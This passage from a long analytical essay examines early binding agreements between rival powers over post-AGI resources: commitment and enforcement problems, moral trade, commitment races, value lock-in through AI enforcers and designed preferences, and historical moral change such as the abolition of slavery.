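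Enforcement is a bigger problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides know of settlements they would prefer, because neither can commit to keeping one. An intelligence explosion could cause such a shift. An even split needs no enforcer at first, since a side with a 60 per cent chance of winning would give up 5,000 units for a gamble worth about 250. Once its chance passes 92.5 per cent, though, it gains by breaking the deal and restarting the race. The enforcer must therefore be able to restrain a side that has almost won. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the essay, objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals. This objection seems right unless there is enforcement of the kind described in the previous section.

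The model also leaves no room for learning to improve the deal. North and East are dividing a fixed total, so better information only spoils their insurance. When people also have decisions to make, information can improve those decisions, as Hatchondo notes about investment. Li and Rosen (1998), in *Unraveling in Matching Markets*, found this trade-off in job markets, where early contracts insure people against proving less productive than they hoped but put some of them in the wrong jobs. American college football had a similar problem until 1992, because the organisers of the post-season bowl games paired teams sometimes several weeks before the regular season ended, when they didn't yet know which teams would finish strongest. The organisers then moved the pairing later, and Fréchette, Roth and Unver (2007), in *Unraveling yields inefficient matchings*, used television audiences to measure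 how much the choice of teams mattered.

The case for committing early is therefore strongest for a share agreement, which fixes only who controls which part of the resources. It is much weaker for a use agreement, which fixes what people may do with the resources, because later knowledge could improve that decision.

### Deals about the size of the total and about moral questions

Forethought describes two other kinds of early deal, mainly between individuals. The parties can gain from these deals even if they agree about the odds, as in the deal between North and East.

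People can trade on uncertainty about how rich the future will be. Suppose that Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if governments auction off space resources and 10 if they don't, with even odds. Annie cares only about her average, while Bob values resources logarithmically. He promises her 30 units if the auctions happen, and she promises him 8 if they don't. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his gamble rises from 31.6 to 35.5.

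Rivals can also agree to a trade that depends on the answer to a moral question. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, and that resources would then do 100 times as much good as otherwise. Ben values resources equally either way. Each has 50 units. Ben promises Ava all of his if that view proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4, while the good she expects to do almost doubles, from 545 to about 1,040 on her scale. The hard part is agreeing on who will decide whether the view is correct. Forethought suggests asking a future AI model that both trust, using a question whose wording they agree on in advance.

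Individuals can use courts, but that may not help much here. Courts in most common-law countries generally don't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and most of the wealth created by AGI might be a windfall of that kind.

### Would early terms be fairer?

Forethought compares early deals with choices behind a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that such people would choose whatever maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, provided that each of them maximises expected utility. In 1971 John Rawls argued that they would instead make the worst position as good as possible. In both versions, people can't choose rules to favour themselves because they don't know which rules would do so. Similarly, as long as North might lose,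 it has a reason to want terms a loser could tolerate. Once it knows it will win, it can demand whatever its power allows.

However, ignorance alone doesn't make the terms fair. At even odds, both sides would rather accept any split between 1 per cent and 99 per cent than race, so bargaining still determines the split within that range. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect each party's power, even if this offends our sense of fairness. If North already has a 90 per cent chance of winning, both sides have a good idea of who will win, so ignorance does less to make the terms fair.

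North and East are also uncertain only about who will win. Unlike the people in Rawls's thought experiment, they know their own religion and moral outlook. Two dictatorships could agree on an even split and then each impose its own creed on its half of the future. Smaller countries and future generations would have no say in the terms.

People may also differ in how well they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought cites this as a warning and proposes safeguards for early deals.

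### Moral trade

If power were divided early, parties with different values would each have something to trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. For example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul cares most about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat, and both think the world is better for it. Even direct opponents can trade. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and another the same amount to a gun-control charity, both may prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam.

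Tomasik applies the idea to a race for AGI between ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so an even chance of winning is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care most about large animals and the diversity of species, and the animal welfarists could prevent a great deal of suffering among insects without harming either. Such a compromise might be worth 60 to each side. Tomasik thinks space would be easiest to divide before anyone sends out the first probes.

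Binding commitments would solve only part of the trust problem. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, and monitoring or a forfeitable deposit can help with that. But she also needs to believe that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and thinks contract law can't help secure it. He finds it easiest between friends and over short periods, and two great powers settling the distant future would have neither advantage. A power might even exaggerate its plans to do something its rival hates so that the rival will pay it to drop them. The technology that makes promises credible would also make threats and extortion credible.

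Still, much may depend on such trades, because people may keep disagreeing even after reflecting well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that if only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, trade or compromise between people with different values is the most likely way to reach one.

### The race to commit first

Each party can also bind itself alone, and may gain by doing so before its rival does. With even odds of winning the race, East prefers any share above 100 units to racing. If North irrevocably commits to taking 9,800, East's best response is to accept the remaining 200. East could do the same to North by committing first. If each commits before learning that the other has, no division can satisfy both commitments, so they race.

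Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, gives the example of two drivers heading towards each other in a game of chicken. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once they crash. This race to commit affects agents that consider only the consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation came about. Such agents will make a threat if it is likely to work, and give in to one if resisting would be worse. As a group they would do better to learn about the world and each other before committing to anything, but each can gain by committing sooner, even though it knows less then.

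Committing early can be dangerous even with good intentions. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies severely, but use slightly different formulas to decide what counts as an unreasonable demand. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war. He argues that even systems this capable may not foresee the disaster in time, because they face pressure to commit before they have become wise enough, though he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

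DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes some ways out of this problem. AI systems can make their commitments depend on each other's. For example, a system might demand everything from an opponent that will provably give in, but otherwise insist on only half. It can also commit to part of a policy and leave the rest open until it has learned more. Or it can refuse to find out what its rival has committed to, so that the rival gains nothing by committing first, although this is risky if both do it.

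DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests that rivals could bargain exactly as they would have anyway, but agree beforehand to accept the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails, instead of fighting a real one. Hasty commitments could rule out this arrangement. For example, two AI systems might each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before either could verify what the other had done. This gives rivals another reason to reach a joint agreement early, even one that settles only how they will bargain later.

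### If nobody binds themselves

Avoiding early agreements would not necessarily give people more time to reflect. If one power pulls ahead before its rivals have signed anything, it may have no reason to negotiate, and its values could prevail simply because it won.

Even if nobody wins outright, competition may push everyone towards an outcome that none of them would choose. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build AGI. Once the market exceeds a critical size, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In some versions of the model, the outcome improves when companies have a way to commit themselves.

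Competition can also change values, because groups whose values help them grow tend to gain influence over the rest. Forethought suggests that this may explain some of what looks like moral progress. Liberal and egalitarian views may have spread partly because societies that held them did better economically, rather than because people found better arguments for them. If so, there is little reason to expect the trend to continue after AGI, when human labour would no longer have economic value.

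## How could an agreement freeze values if the parties can agree to change it?

If reflection improves the values of everyone who signed an agreement, they will all want better terms and can adopt them together. An agreement that binds each party unless all of them consent to change or end it therefore seems unable to freeze anyone's values. "Those who make a contract, may unmake it," Judge Cardozo wrote in *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Co*, and states can likewise end a treaty at any time if every party consents.

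Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who worry about lock-in, grant part of this objection in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They say that perhaps almost nobody would build an ultra-stable institution whose goal they could not later change, and that most people might reach fairly similar ideas about what is good if they thought for long enough. If both are true, rivals will include terms for releasing each other from their agreements and will eventually want to use those terms for the same purpose.

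Suppose North and East jointly settle the planets of some distant region and agree to turn 50 per cent of them into wilderness with wild animals. North would have preferred 40 per cent and East 60. Each can veto a change, and each accepts any change that brings the figure closer to its preference. A century later, both have learned that wild animals suffer more than they had supposed. If North now prefers 10 per cent and East 30, they will settle on a new figure between those two, so the agreement will not have frozen their earlier values.

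But suppose East's preferred figure has fallen only to 45 per cent. East will refuse to go below 40, because any lower figure would be further from 45 than the current 50 is. North wants a reduction of 40 points but can get 10 at most, even though both powers have changed their minds in the same direction. If East still prefers 50 or more, the figure stays at 50. The parties can replace their old terms only if their values move far enough in the same direction. Otherwise the terms stay in force, whatever their merits, because the parties cannot agree on a replacement.

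### Where consent fails

A party that profits from the old terms has a further reason to refuse a change. Suppose East earns 10 units a year from tourists who visit the wilderness planets. If a change is worth 15 units a year to North, North can pay East 12 to consent, and both gain. So with only two parties, a veto may affect who pays for a reform more than whether it happens. But if ten parties hold a veto and each demands 2 units, the reform fails because they want 20 units for something worth 15. A reform also fails if nobody with money wants it enough. The wild animals, future generations and others who have no vote in the deal can offer East nothing.

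Even if East's values had really improved, it might not give up the income without payment. Some parties would, but people can see that a practice is wrong and still not want to lose the money, as many American slaveholders did.

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the political scientist Scharpf found this problem in both German federalism and the European Community. In both, member governments took part directly in central decisions, and in practice all of them had to agree. Scharpf argued that this arrangement systematically leads to poor policy unless the governments try to solve problems together instead of bargaining. The result in Europe was "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress". Rivals who needed an enforcer to trust each other will probably bargain.

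The device that enforces the deal may also have no procedure for releasing the parties. Such a procedure is hard to design. The enforcer has to recognise the parties, but in a century North may have split into two states or lost its government in a coup. It also has to distinguish free consent from consent obtained by threats, and the side that is ahead has the most to gain from forcing an "agreed" amendment on the other. A cautious designer might decide that having no release procedure is safer than having one that somebody could capture.

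Parties can also make a contract hard to change without AI. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, described a technique for cases where courts won't enforce a ban on changes. The parties promise to give the benefits of any change to a trust with many beneficiaries, so they gain nothing by changing the contract. Davis found no indication that anyone uses this technique and thought that demand for unchangeable contracts might be low, though people may also not have heard of the technique. This is some evidence for the mutual-consent objection. However, commercial partners can rely on courts, and they rarely need to deter each other with threats that both would later prefer to drop.

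Davis's trust would also block some changes more than others, because it takes away whatever the parties gain from a change. If they want a change because they have decided that the old terms are wrong, and it brings them no material benefit, they have nothing to hand over and the trust doesn't stop them. A joint enforcer that refuses all amendments would block that change too.

### Reading the text as its authors would

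People can also change an agreement without amending it, by reading old words in a new way. Suppose North and East ban cruelty to "persons", and the drafters have only human beings in mind. Later, most people in both countries come to think that some digital minds are persons too. Human judges could extend the word to cover them without an amendment. But if the enforcer reloads the drafters' original AI system, it will get the drafters' answer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. If computers become able to emulate human brains, an institution could also store copies of the drafters' minds and ask them directly.

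A stored copy would first have to learn about the new situation, and what it learns might change its mind. If a fresh copy reads a century of argument about digital minds and concludes that they are persons, it may have discovered what the drafters' principle implied, or it may have drifted away from that principle. The designers must decide in advance how the enforcer should treat such a case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list some warning signs of drift, such as a system endorsing options that less informed versions of itself strongly reject, or its thoughts showing doubt about the institution's original principles. They expect engineers could usually find the reason and modify the system to behave as desired.

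This makes sense if the system has become corrupted. But people who are improving morally also come to reject things they once accepted and to doubt the principles they grew up with. An enforcer designed to correct every such change would treat moral progress as a malfunction. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope that few institutions would refuse to pursue philosophical questions. But rivals might choose an enforcer that refuses, because each would fear that the other had planted the argument that changed its mind. The parties could still amend the text, but only if none of them vetoed the change.

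### Parties that fix their own values

Most commitment devices penalize a party for breaking a promise it wants to break, or prevent it from doing so. A party could instead change what it wants. In the game between North and East, suppose North alters the AI systems that govern on its behalf so that they value keeping the agreement 2 units more when East also keeps it. If East keeps the agreement, North now gets 5 instead of 3 from keeping it too, and still gets 4 from breaking it. If East breaks the agreement, North gets 1 from breaking it too and 0 from keeping it, so East cannot exploit the change. If both sides make this change and can verify it, each has good reason to expect the other to comply, and they may not need an enforcer.

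*Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that people will probably be able to change their own preferences precisely. Engineers could edit the code or neural weights that represent a digital person's preferences, and advances in neuroscience might eventually make similar changes possible in biological brains. In one of the essay's examples, a political extremist makes their loyalty to a party irrevocable to prove how deep it is. Ordinary people under social pressure might similarly give themselves an unshakeable abhorrence of views that their community condemns. Some preferences also make their own removal unlikely, because someone who wants to obey a religious teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has little reason to undo the change.

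After such a change, the parties may still have the right to release each other but never want to use it. How much they have frozen depends on what they fixed. If North fixes only a disposition to keep its promises until East releases it, its other values can still develop, and it can ask East for new terms. If North fixes an attachment to the terms themselves, it will never ask for new ones. East might still insist on that attachment, because it fears that North, if it keeps reflecting, will decide it no longer has to keep its promises.

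A state also has to convince its rival that future leaders and citizens will keep the promise. After AGI, most new beings will probably be AI systems, and people will be able to design their preferences. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that a dictator who designed a population this way would not need to watch it, because nobody would rebel. Two powers could make a treaty very secure by designing successors who are loyal to it. But those successors would probably never propose an amendment, and their consent to the old terms would show only that the design had worked.

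### Dividing resources instead of agreeing on their use

North needed East's consent in the wilderness example because they had made a use agreement. If they had made a share agreement and each taken half the planets, North could have stopped creating wilderness on its half as soon as it changed its mind, and East could have kept as much wilderness as it liked on the other half. Forethought's essay on post-AGI agreements suggests limiting early deals about future resources to ownership, which would leave each side free to correct most of its own moral mistakes.

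Even a share agreement has to restrict some uses, because it cannot last if either side may build weapons able to seize the other's half. Forethought also considers restricting uses that other people regard as major wrongs. These restrictions could protect victims whom a share agreement would otherwise leave unprotected from whoever owns their planet, but they might also lock in one period's opinions about which wrongs are major. If the parties can trade, they may also reintroduce restrictions on use themselves. North might pay East to keep East's planets lifeless forever, and East would then need North's consent if it later changed its mind.

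A share agreement can also entrench whoever controls a share. North's freedom to change its mind is its rulers' freedom to change theirs. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate it closely, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered, and a share agreement would guarantee that no outsider did. Its ruler would also have little reason to reconsider his values, since he would never have to defend them in open debate.

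Much would depend on whom the agreement names as owner. If it gives half the planets to North's government, the enforcer may treat a revolution in North as an attempt to steal them. If it gives them to North's people, the enforcer will have to judge who speaks for the people.

In space, an early division of star systems might persist without any enforcer. If the systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them. A finders-keepers rule would favour the groups most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Owners could later trade or give away their systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. MacAskill thinks the division could come surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star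 system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light.

### One AI that serves both sides

Rivals could also merge their goals by building a single AI to act for both of them. Under the assumptions of a theorem by Harsanyi, the AI should maximise a fixed weighted sum of the two sides' utilities, so the sides would only have to bargain over the weights. But *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that this doesn't generally work if the two sides, or "principals", have different beliefs. Critch and Russell wanted to make joint ownership of powerful AI attractive enough that nations would choose it over an arms race.

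They give the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. But a robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's values cannot carry out the bet, because the colour doesn't change how much either of them values the cake. With equal weights it always splits the cake, since 20 + 20 is more than 30.

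Critch and Russell proved that a plan is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for one principal without being worse for the other, only if the weights shift in a particular way. Call the principals A and B. After the AI has observed *o*, it must choose the action *a* that maximises

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[U_A | o, a] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[U_B | o, a]

Here w_A is A's starting weight, and P_A(o) is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to o, what the AI has observed. E_A[U_A | o, a] is the utility A would expect from action a, given those beliefs and the observation. The terms for B work the same way. If A and B have the same original beliefs, P_A(o) always equals P_B(o), so the ratio of their weights stays constant and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's rule.

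Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the AI observes something to which A gave probability 0.8 and B gave 0.4. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for B, so A now has two thirds of the weight and B has one third. After a second observation with the same probabilities, the weights are 80 and 20 per cent, and after five, A has 97 per cent.

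B accepts this rule because B expects to gain influence from it. A gave a probability of 0.2 that the observation wouldn't occur, and B gave 0.6. If it doesn't occur, B's weight rises to three quarters. By B's own probabilities, B's average weight after the first observation will be 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 3/4, or about 58 per cent. A's average weight by A's probabilities is also about 58 per cent, so each side expects to gain influence at the other's expense. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a longer version of the work, Critch (2017) says that the parties must accept this shift or forgo possible gains. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Serving only one side is also Pareto optimal, so the starting weights depend on bargaining power.

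Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind that moved around a small grid containing a separate goal for each principal. The first principal believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that the ground was slippery and each move had a 0.2 probability of failing. In fact every move succeeded. The agent initially headed for the second principal's goal, but each success was evidence against that principal's beliefs. After eight successes, the second principal's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, of its starting value, and the agent turned towards the first principal's goal. Desai and colleagues also calculated how well the second principal would expect to do at each step, and found that this fell sharply once the agent turned.

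In another run, the agent was on slippery ground and its first move failed. The weight of the principal who had considered this impossible fell to zero. The rule updates weights by multiplying them, so a weight of zero can never recover. A party could therefore permanently lose all its influence because of one overconfident belief at signing, however wise its values later became.

A party in that position will want to renegotiate, but the winner can veto new terms. Desai and colleagues note that the losing side may be tempted to end cooperation. The deal needs a strong commitment because it will disappoint someone. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled. They leave the case where the principals keep some control over the AI for future work.

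A and B may also be wrong to want the deal. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever colour the cake turns out to be, while splitting the cake would have produced 40. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because they disagree about the facts, and at least one of them is badly wrong. Economists call this spurious unanimity. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) cites an earlier example of two duellists whose differences in beliefs and tastes cancel out, so that they appear to agree. Both may want to fight because each is confident of winning. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) avoids the problem by respecting unanimous preferences only when people have the same tastes. On that principle, an impartial adviser could reject Alice and Bob's bet even though both want it.

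Even where the bet is reasonable, it doesn't correct anyone's values. The AI learns about the world and changes how much weight it gives each principal's goals, but the goals stay as they were at signing. The rule also rewards accurate prediction rather than moral insight. If a cruel government forecasts better than a humane one, the AI will gradually give more weight to the cruel government's goals.

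This could look like moral progress from the inside. Critch points out that the AI behaves as if it were uncertain which of two packages is correct, each combining one principal's picture of the world with that principal's values. Evidence for a principal's picture of the world then also counts as evidence for that principal's values. Critch suggests that if people's minds work in roughly this way, coming to favour one set of values might feel like "finding an answer" to a moral question. Real reconsideration would be possible only if a principal asked the AI from the start to serve whatever values that principal later held.

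### How short entrenchment can become permanent

Even a short agreement can carry these dangers, because those who hold power during its term can use that time to secure the next term. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. During those years they find a way to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Each method only has to work long enough for them to find a better one. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

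A simple calculation shows why this is so powerful. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage. Their chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent. Their chance of surviving twenty stages, or over 10 million years, is about 12 per cent. If the risk also halves at each stage, their chance of staying in power never falls below about 81 per cent. By contrast, a regime with a constant 1 per cent chance of falling each year is about as secure in its first decade, but has only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years.

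The agreement can grow in scope as well as length. A group might begin by securing only its own position and later entrench particular laws. Or the whole world might commit to a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to much more. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that even the American founders may have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal ideas into institutions enforced by AGI.

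Each extension may also look reasonable at the time. An intelligence explosion could make biological weapons widely available, and the surveillance used to guard against them would also protect those in power. Leaders who believe in their values will think it reckless to risk a takeover by people with worse ones, and that argument will seem just as good at every later stage.

Mutual consent offers little protection here, because North and East may both want the extension. An agreement between the strongest powers could also weaken the outside rivals who might otherwise end their rule. A rule that keeps the chance of replacement from shrinking would stop the process. The parties could ban themselves from using one term to secure the next, for example by designing loyal successors or disarming everyone outside the agreement. They could also have the enforcer dismantle itself at the end of the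 term unless people who hold no power under the agreement vote to keep it. The parties would have to adopt these rules before the first term began and make them binding even if every party later agreed to drop them.

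## How much would be lost if present values were frozen?

An agreement that froze values would do little harm if those values were already right, but Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that they probably aren't. He thinks liberal Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He uses the term for serious, large-scale wrongdoing, such as slavery, that involves much of society, including people who only buy its products or fail to object.

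Williams's first reason is that nearly every other society has done so. The Romans thought themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Even careful thinkers made such mistakes. Kant was an early advocate of universal democracy and international cooperation, but the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out that he also thought women had no place in civil society and that killing illegitimate children was acceptable. Some generation may be the first to get everything right, but Williams expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

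There is reason to doubt present values even if it seems circular to use them to condemn the past. Either they are right that almost every earlier society was badly wrong while feeling sure of itself, or they are wrong about the past and already contain a serious error. A better objection is that modern democracies have ways of finding their mistakes that Rome lacked, such as a free press and universal suffrage. But these help only as long as people can act on what they find, and a frozen agreement would prevent that.

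Williams also argues that a society can go wrong in many ways. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices, such as the way their country treats prisoners or the world's poor, is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. If they were perfectly correlated, it would stay at 95 per cent. If no two errors could occur together, it would fall to 1 − 15 × 0.05 = 25 per cent. Williams notes that many errors do exclude each other, since a country can punish criminals too harshly or too leniently but not both. For the same reason, drafters often have no cautious option.

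The same calculation suggests keeping agreements narrow. At 95 per cent confidence per question, an agreement that settles 3 independent moral questions has an 86 per cent chance of getting them all right, and one that settles 50 has an 8 per cent chance.

### Did slavery have to end?

Most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all assumed it could not be changed. A small group in London began campaigning against it in the late 1780s. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that without this campaign, abolition might never have happened.

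Wyman-McCarthy (2023) explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. Brown argued that the loss of the American colonies made Britons unusually willing to reform their empire, and that Quakers and Evangelicals saw abolition as a way to advance causes of their own. Brown puts more weight on the unusual moment and MacAskill on the activists' choices, but neither thinks abolition was inevitable.

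The best-known rival explanation is the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. But research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian Seymour Drescher has shown that Britain's abolition of its own slave trade was "econocide", or economic suicide.

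In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown said he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it no longer paid. He rejected the idea that wealth and education turn people against slavery, since the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to it. Christianity gave the first campaigners some of their arguments, but Christians had created slavery in the Americas, and their churches owned slaves. Brown doubted, too, that machines would eventually have made slave labour pointless, because people have also kept slaves as soldiers, as household servants and for sex.

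He concedes that nobody can prove what would have happened without the campaign, and he thinks the connection with the Industrial Revolution, which took off in the same place at about the same time, deserves another look. So it is plausible but unproven that abolition was contingent. The worry about lock-in doesn't depend on this, however. Even if slavery was bound to end eventually, a fifty-year delay would have condemned millions more people to it.

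If Brown is right, the change depended on people being free to campaign at a time when others would listen. An unalterable treaty among the Atlantic powers in 1780 would probably have protected the slave trade through that period, as the American constitution did for twenty years. The treaty might also have held back other causes. Brown thinks the women's rights movement of the nineteenth century came directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement later made gay rights more likely. Freezing one value may therefore block several later improvements that would have built on its correction.

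Abolitionists needed more than better values. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery while the British blamed American planters, and little changed. An interviewee in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* takes this as a sign that both sides had guilty consciences. MacAskill suspects that people today are in a similar position with factory-farmed meat, which many eat despite sensing that it is wrong. If he is right, an agreement that fixed present practices would take away the time people need to act on values they already hold.

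### Questions on which few people have a view

People today may also have no view on some questions that an agreement has to settle. The clearest case is digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that might have experiences. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that engineers could design such beings to serve willingly, enjoy it and never complain, and that this might still be wrong. Most people have never considered the question. The drafters of a treaty about resources after AGI would have to decide whether digital minds can own any, and if they left digital minds out, an enforcer might treat them as property.

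The usual way of correcting moral mistakes might not work for some groups. People who suffered discrimination helped to end it by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens, which people now kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't do that. Neither can people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them, and digital minds designed to be content wouldn't.

The total loss is hard to estimate. In his 2022 book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. These figures cover every way the future could fall short, not just frozen values, and they depend on his view that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. Someone who thinks most prosperous and peaceful futures are nearly as good as the best would expect far less to be lost in a freeze.

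### Is it progress or only drift?

People today think that values have improved, but they are judging by today's values. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it trivial that values have moved towards modern ones. If Germany had won the Second World War, people might now look back on the steady advance of authoritarian ideas with the same satisfaction. Some apparent agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890. That year, after long pressure from the American government, its president had a revelation that it should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

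The philosopher Michael Huemer interprets the record more hopefully. 200-Proof Liberals' *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) explains that he regards the decline of slavery, torture and genocidal war as a sign that people are moving towards objectively correct values. Both interpretations predict this trend, so we can't choose between them from the trend alone. How people changed their minds is more helpful evidence. British abolitionists published detailed accounts of the slave ships and plantations, and readers who turned against the trade could say what they had not known or had refused to think about. Their change of mind looks like correction, while the many countries that later gave up the trade because Britain pressed them to are closer to the Mormon case.

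Suppose, though, that all past moral change has been drift rather than progress. Present values would then have no special claim to be right, so there would be little reason to preserve them, but also little reason to expect later values to be better. The drift objection therefore leaves Williams's doubts about present values unanswered and challenges only the hope that values will improve over time.

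### Would reflection bring people together?

People who disagree about ethics often want the same things in practice, such as health, wealth and freedom, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a little more thought would settle their differences. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what to use them for. Once everybody has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure above all might want a future of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who values the satisfaction of preferences might find nearly worthless.

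Moral reflection has been compared to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. If each person takes *n* steps of one unit in random directions, the typical distance between them is √(2*n*), which is 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. Better evidence and fewer mistakes in reasoning would bring the walkers closer together, and AI advisers could help a great deal with both. But people could choose advisers who share their starting point, as politicians do now.

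Many people might also refuse to act on the conclusions that reflection led them to. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after years of ethical thought, they could no longer justify favouring their partner. Most people would buy the present anyway.

This limits what one party loses when another party's values freeze. North has little to gain from East's further reflection if it would lead East to values that North dislikes. North would clearly lose the chance to correct its own values in a freeze, but a share agreement would mostly preserve that chance, however much East's values change.

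### Can values be mistaken if there are no moral facts?

Williams writes for fellow moral realists, and he accepts that rejecting realism would defeat all his disaster scenarios. On the simplest alternative, one outcome is better for you than another if and only if you prefer it now. You could then be wrong about how to satisfy your basic preferences, but the preferences themselves could not be wrong. If they were frozen, you would lose nothing by your present standards.

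Most people don't treat their own values that way. They expect to be embarrassed in twenty years by some of the opinions they hold now, and they usually think the embarrassment will be justified. A more sophisticated view accounts for this by equating what is better with what an idealised version of you would prefer, for example one who knew more and reasoned more carefully. On this view, your values are mistaken where they differ from what you would endorse after reflection, and Williams's calculation applies to the convictions you might come to reject.

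But people can reflect in different ways, depending on how much weight they give their first intuitions, how much they value consistency, and how far from their starting point they are willing to end up. If different reasonable ways of reflecting lead to different answers, there may be no fact about whether the original value was a mistake. Almost any reasonable way of reflecting, though, would reject a value that depends on a false belief, such as the belief that some race feels less pain. So an anti-realist can still count many past wrongs as errors and expect present values to contain errors too, but has to leave more cases undecided than Williams does.

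Moral realism makes the possible loss larger without making us much more likely to recover it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the true morality, if there is one, would strike most people as strange, even alien. Many people will avoid learning about it if moral beliefs automatically motivate them, and if moral beliefs don't, people may learn what is right without changing what they do.

### When values get worse

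Moral decline is possible too. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and in 2025 it killed over 70 billion land animals. People have also misused real progress. Brown notes that European powers, after abolishing slavery at home, used its suppression as an excuse to colonise Africa. A generation that had secured freedom of religion or a ban on torture would therefore have good reason to protect it from later generations.

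Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from being locked in later. Suppose a society locks nothing in, and each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a group with bad values gains permanent control. The chance of this happening is 63 per cent within 1,000 years and over 99 per cent within 5,000. To keep reflecting for that long, the society must reduce the annual risk to almost nothing, perhaps by permanently banning any group from seizing the means to end the discussion.

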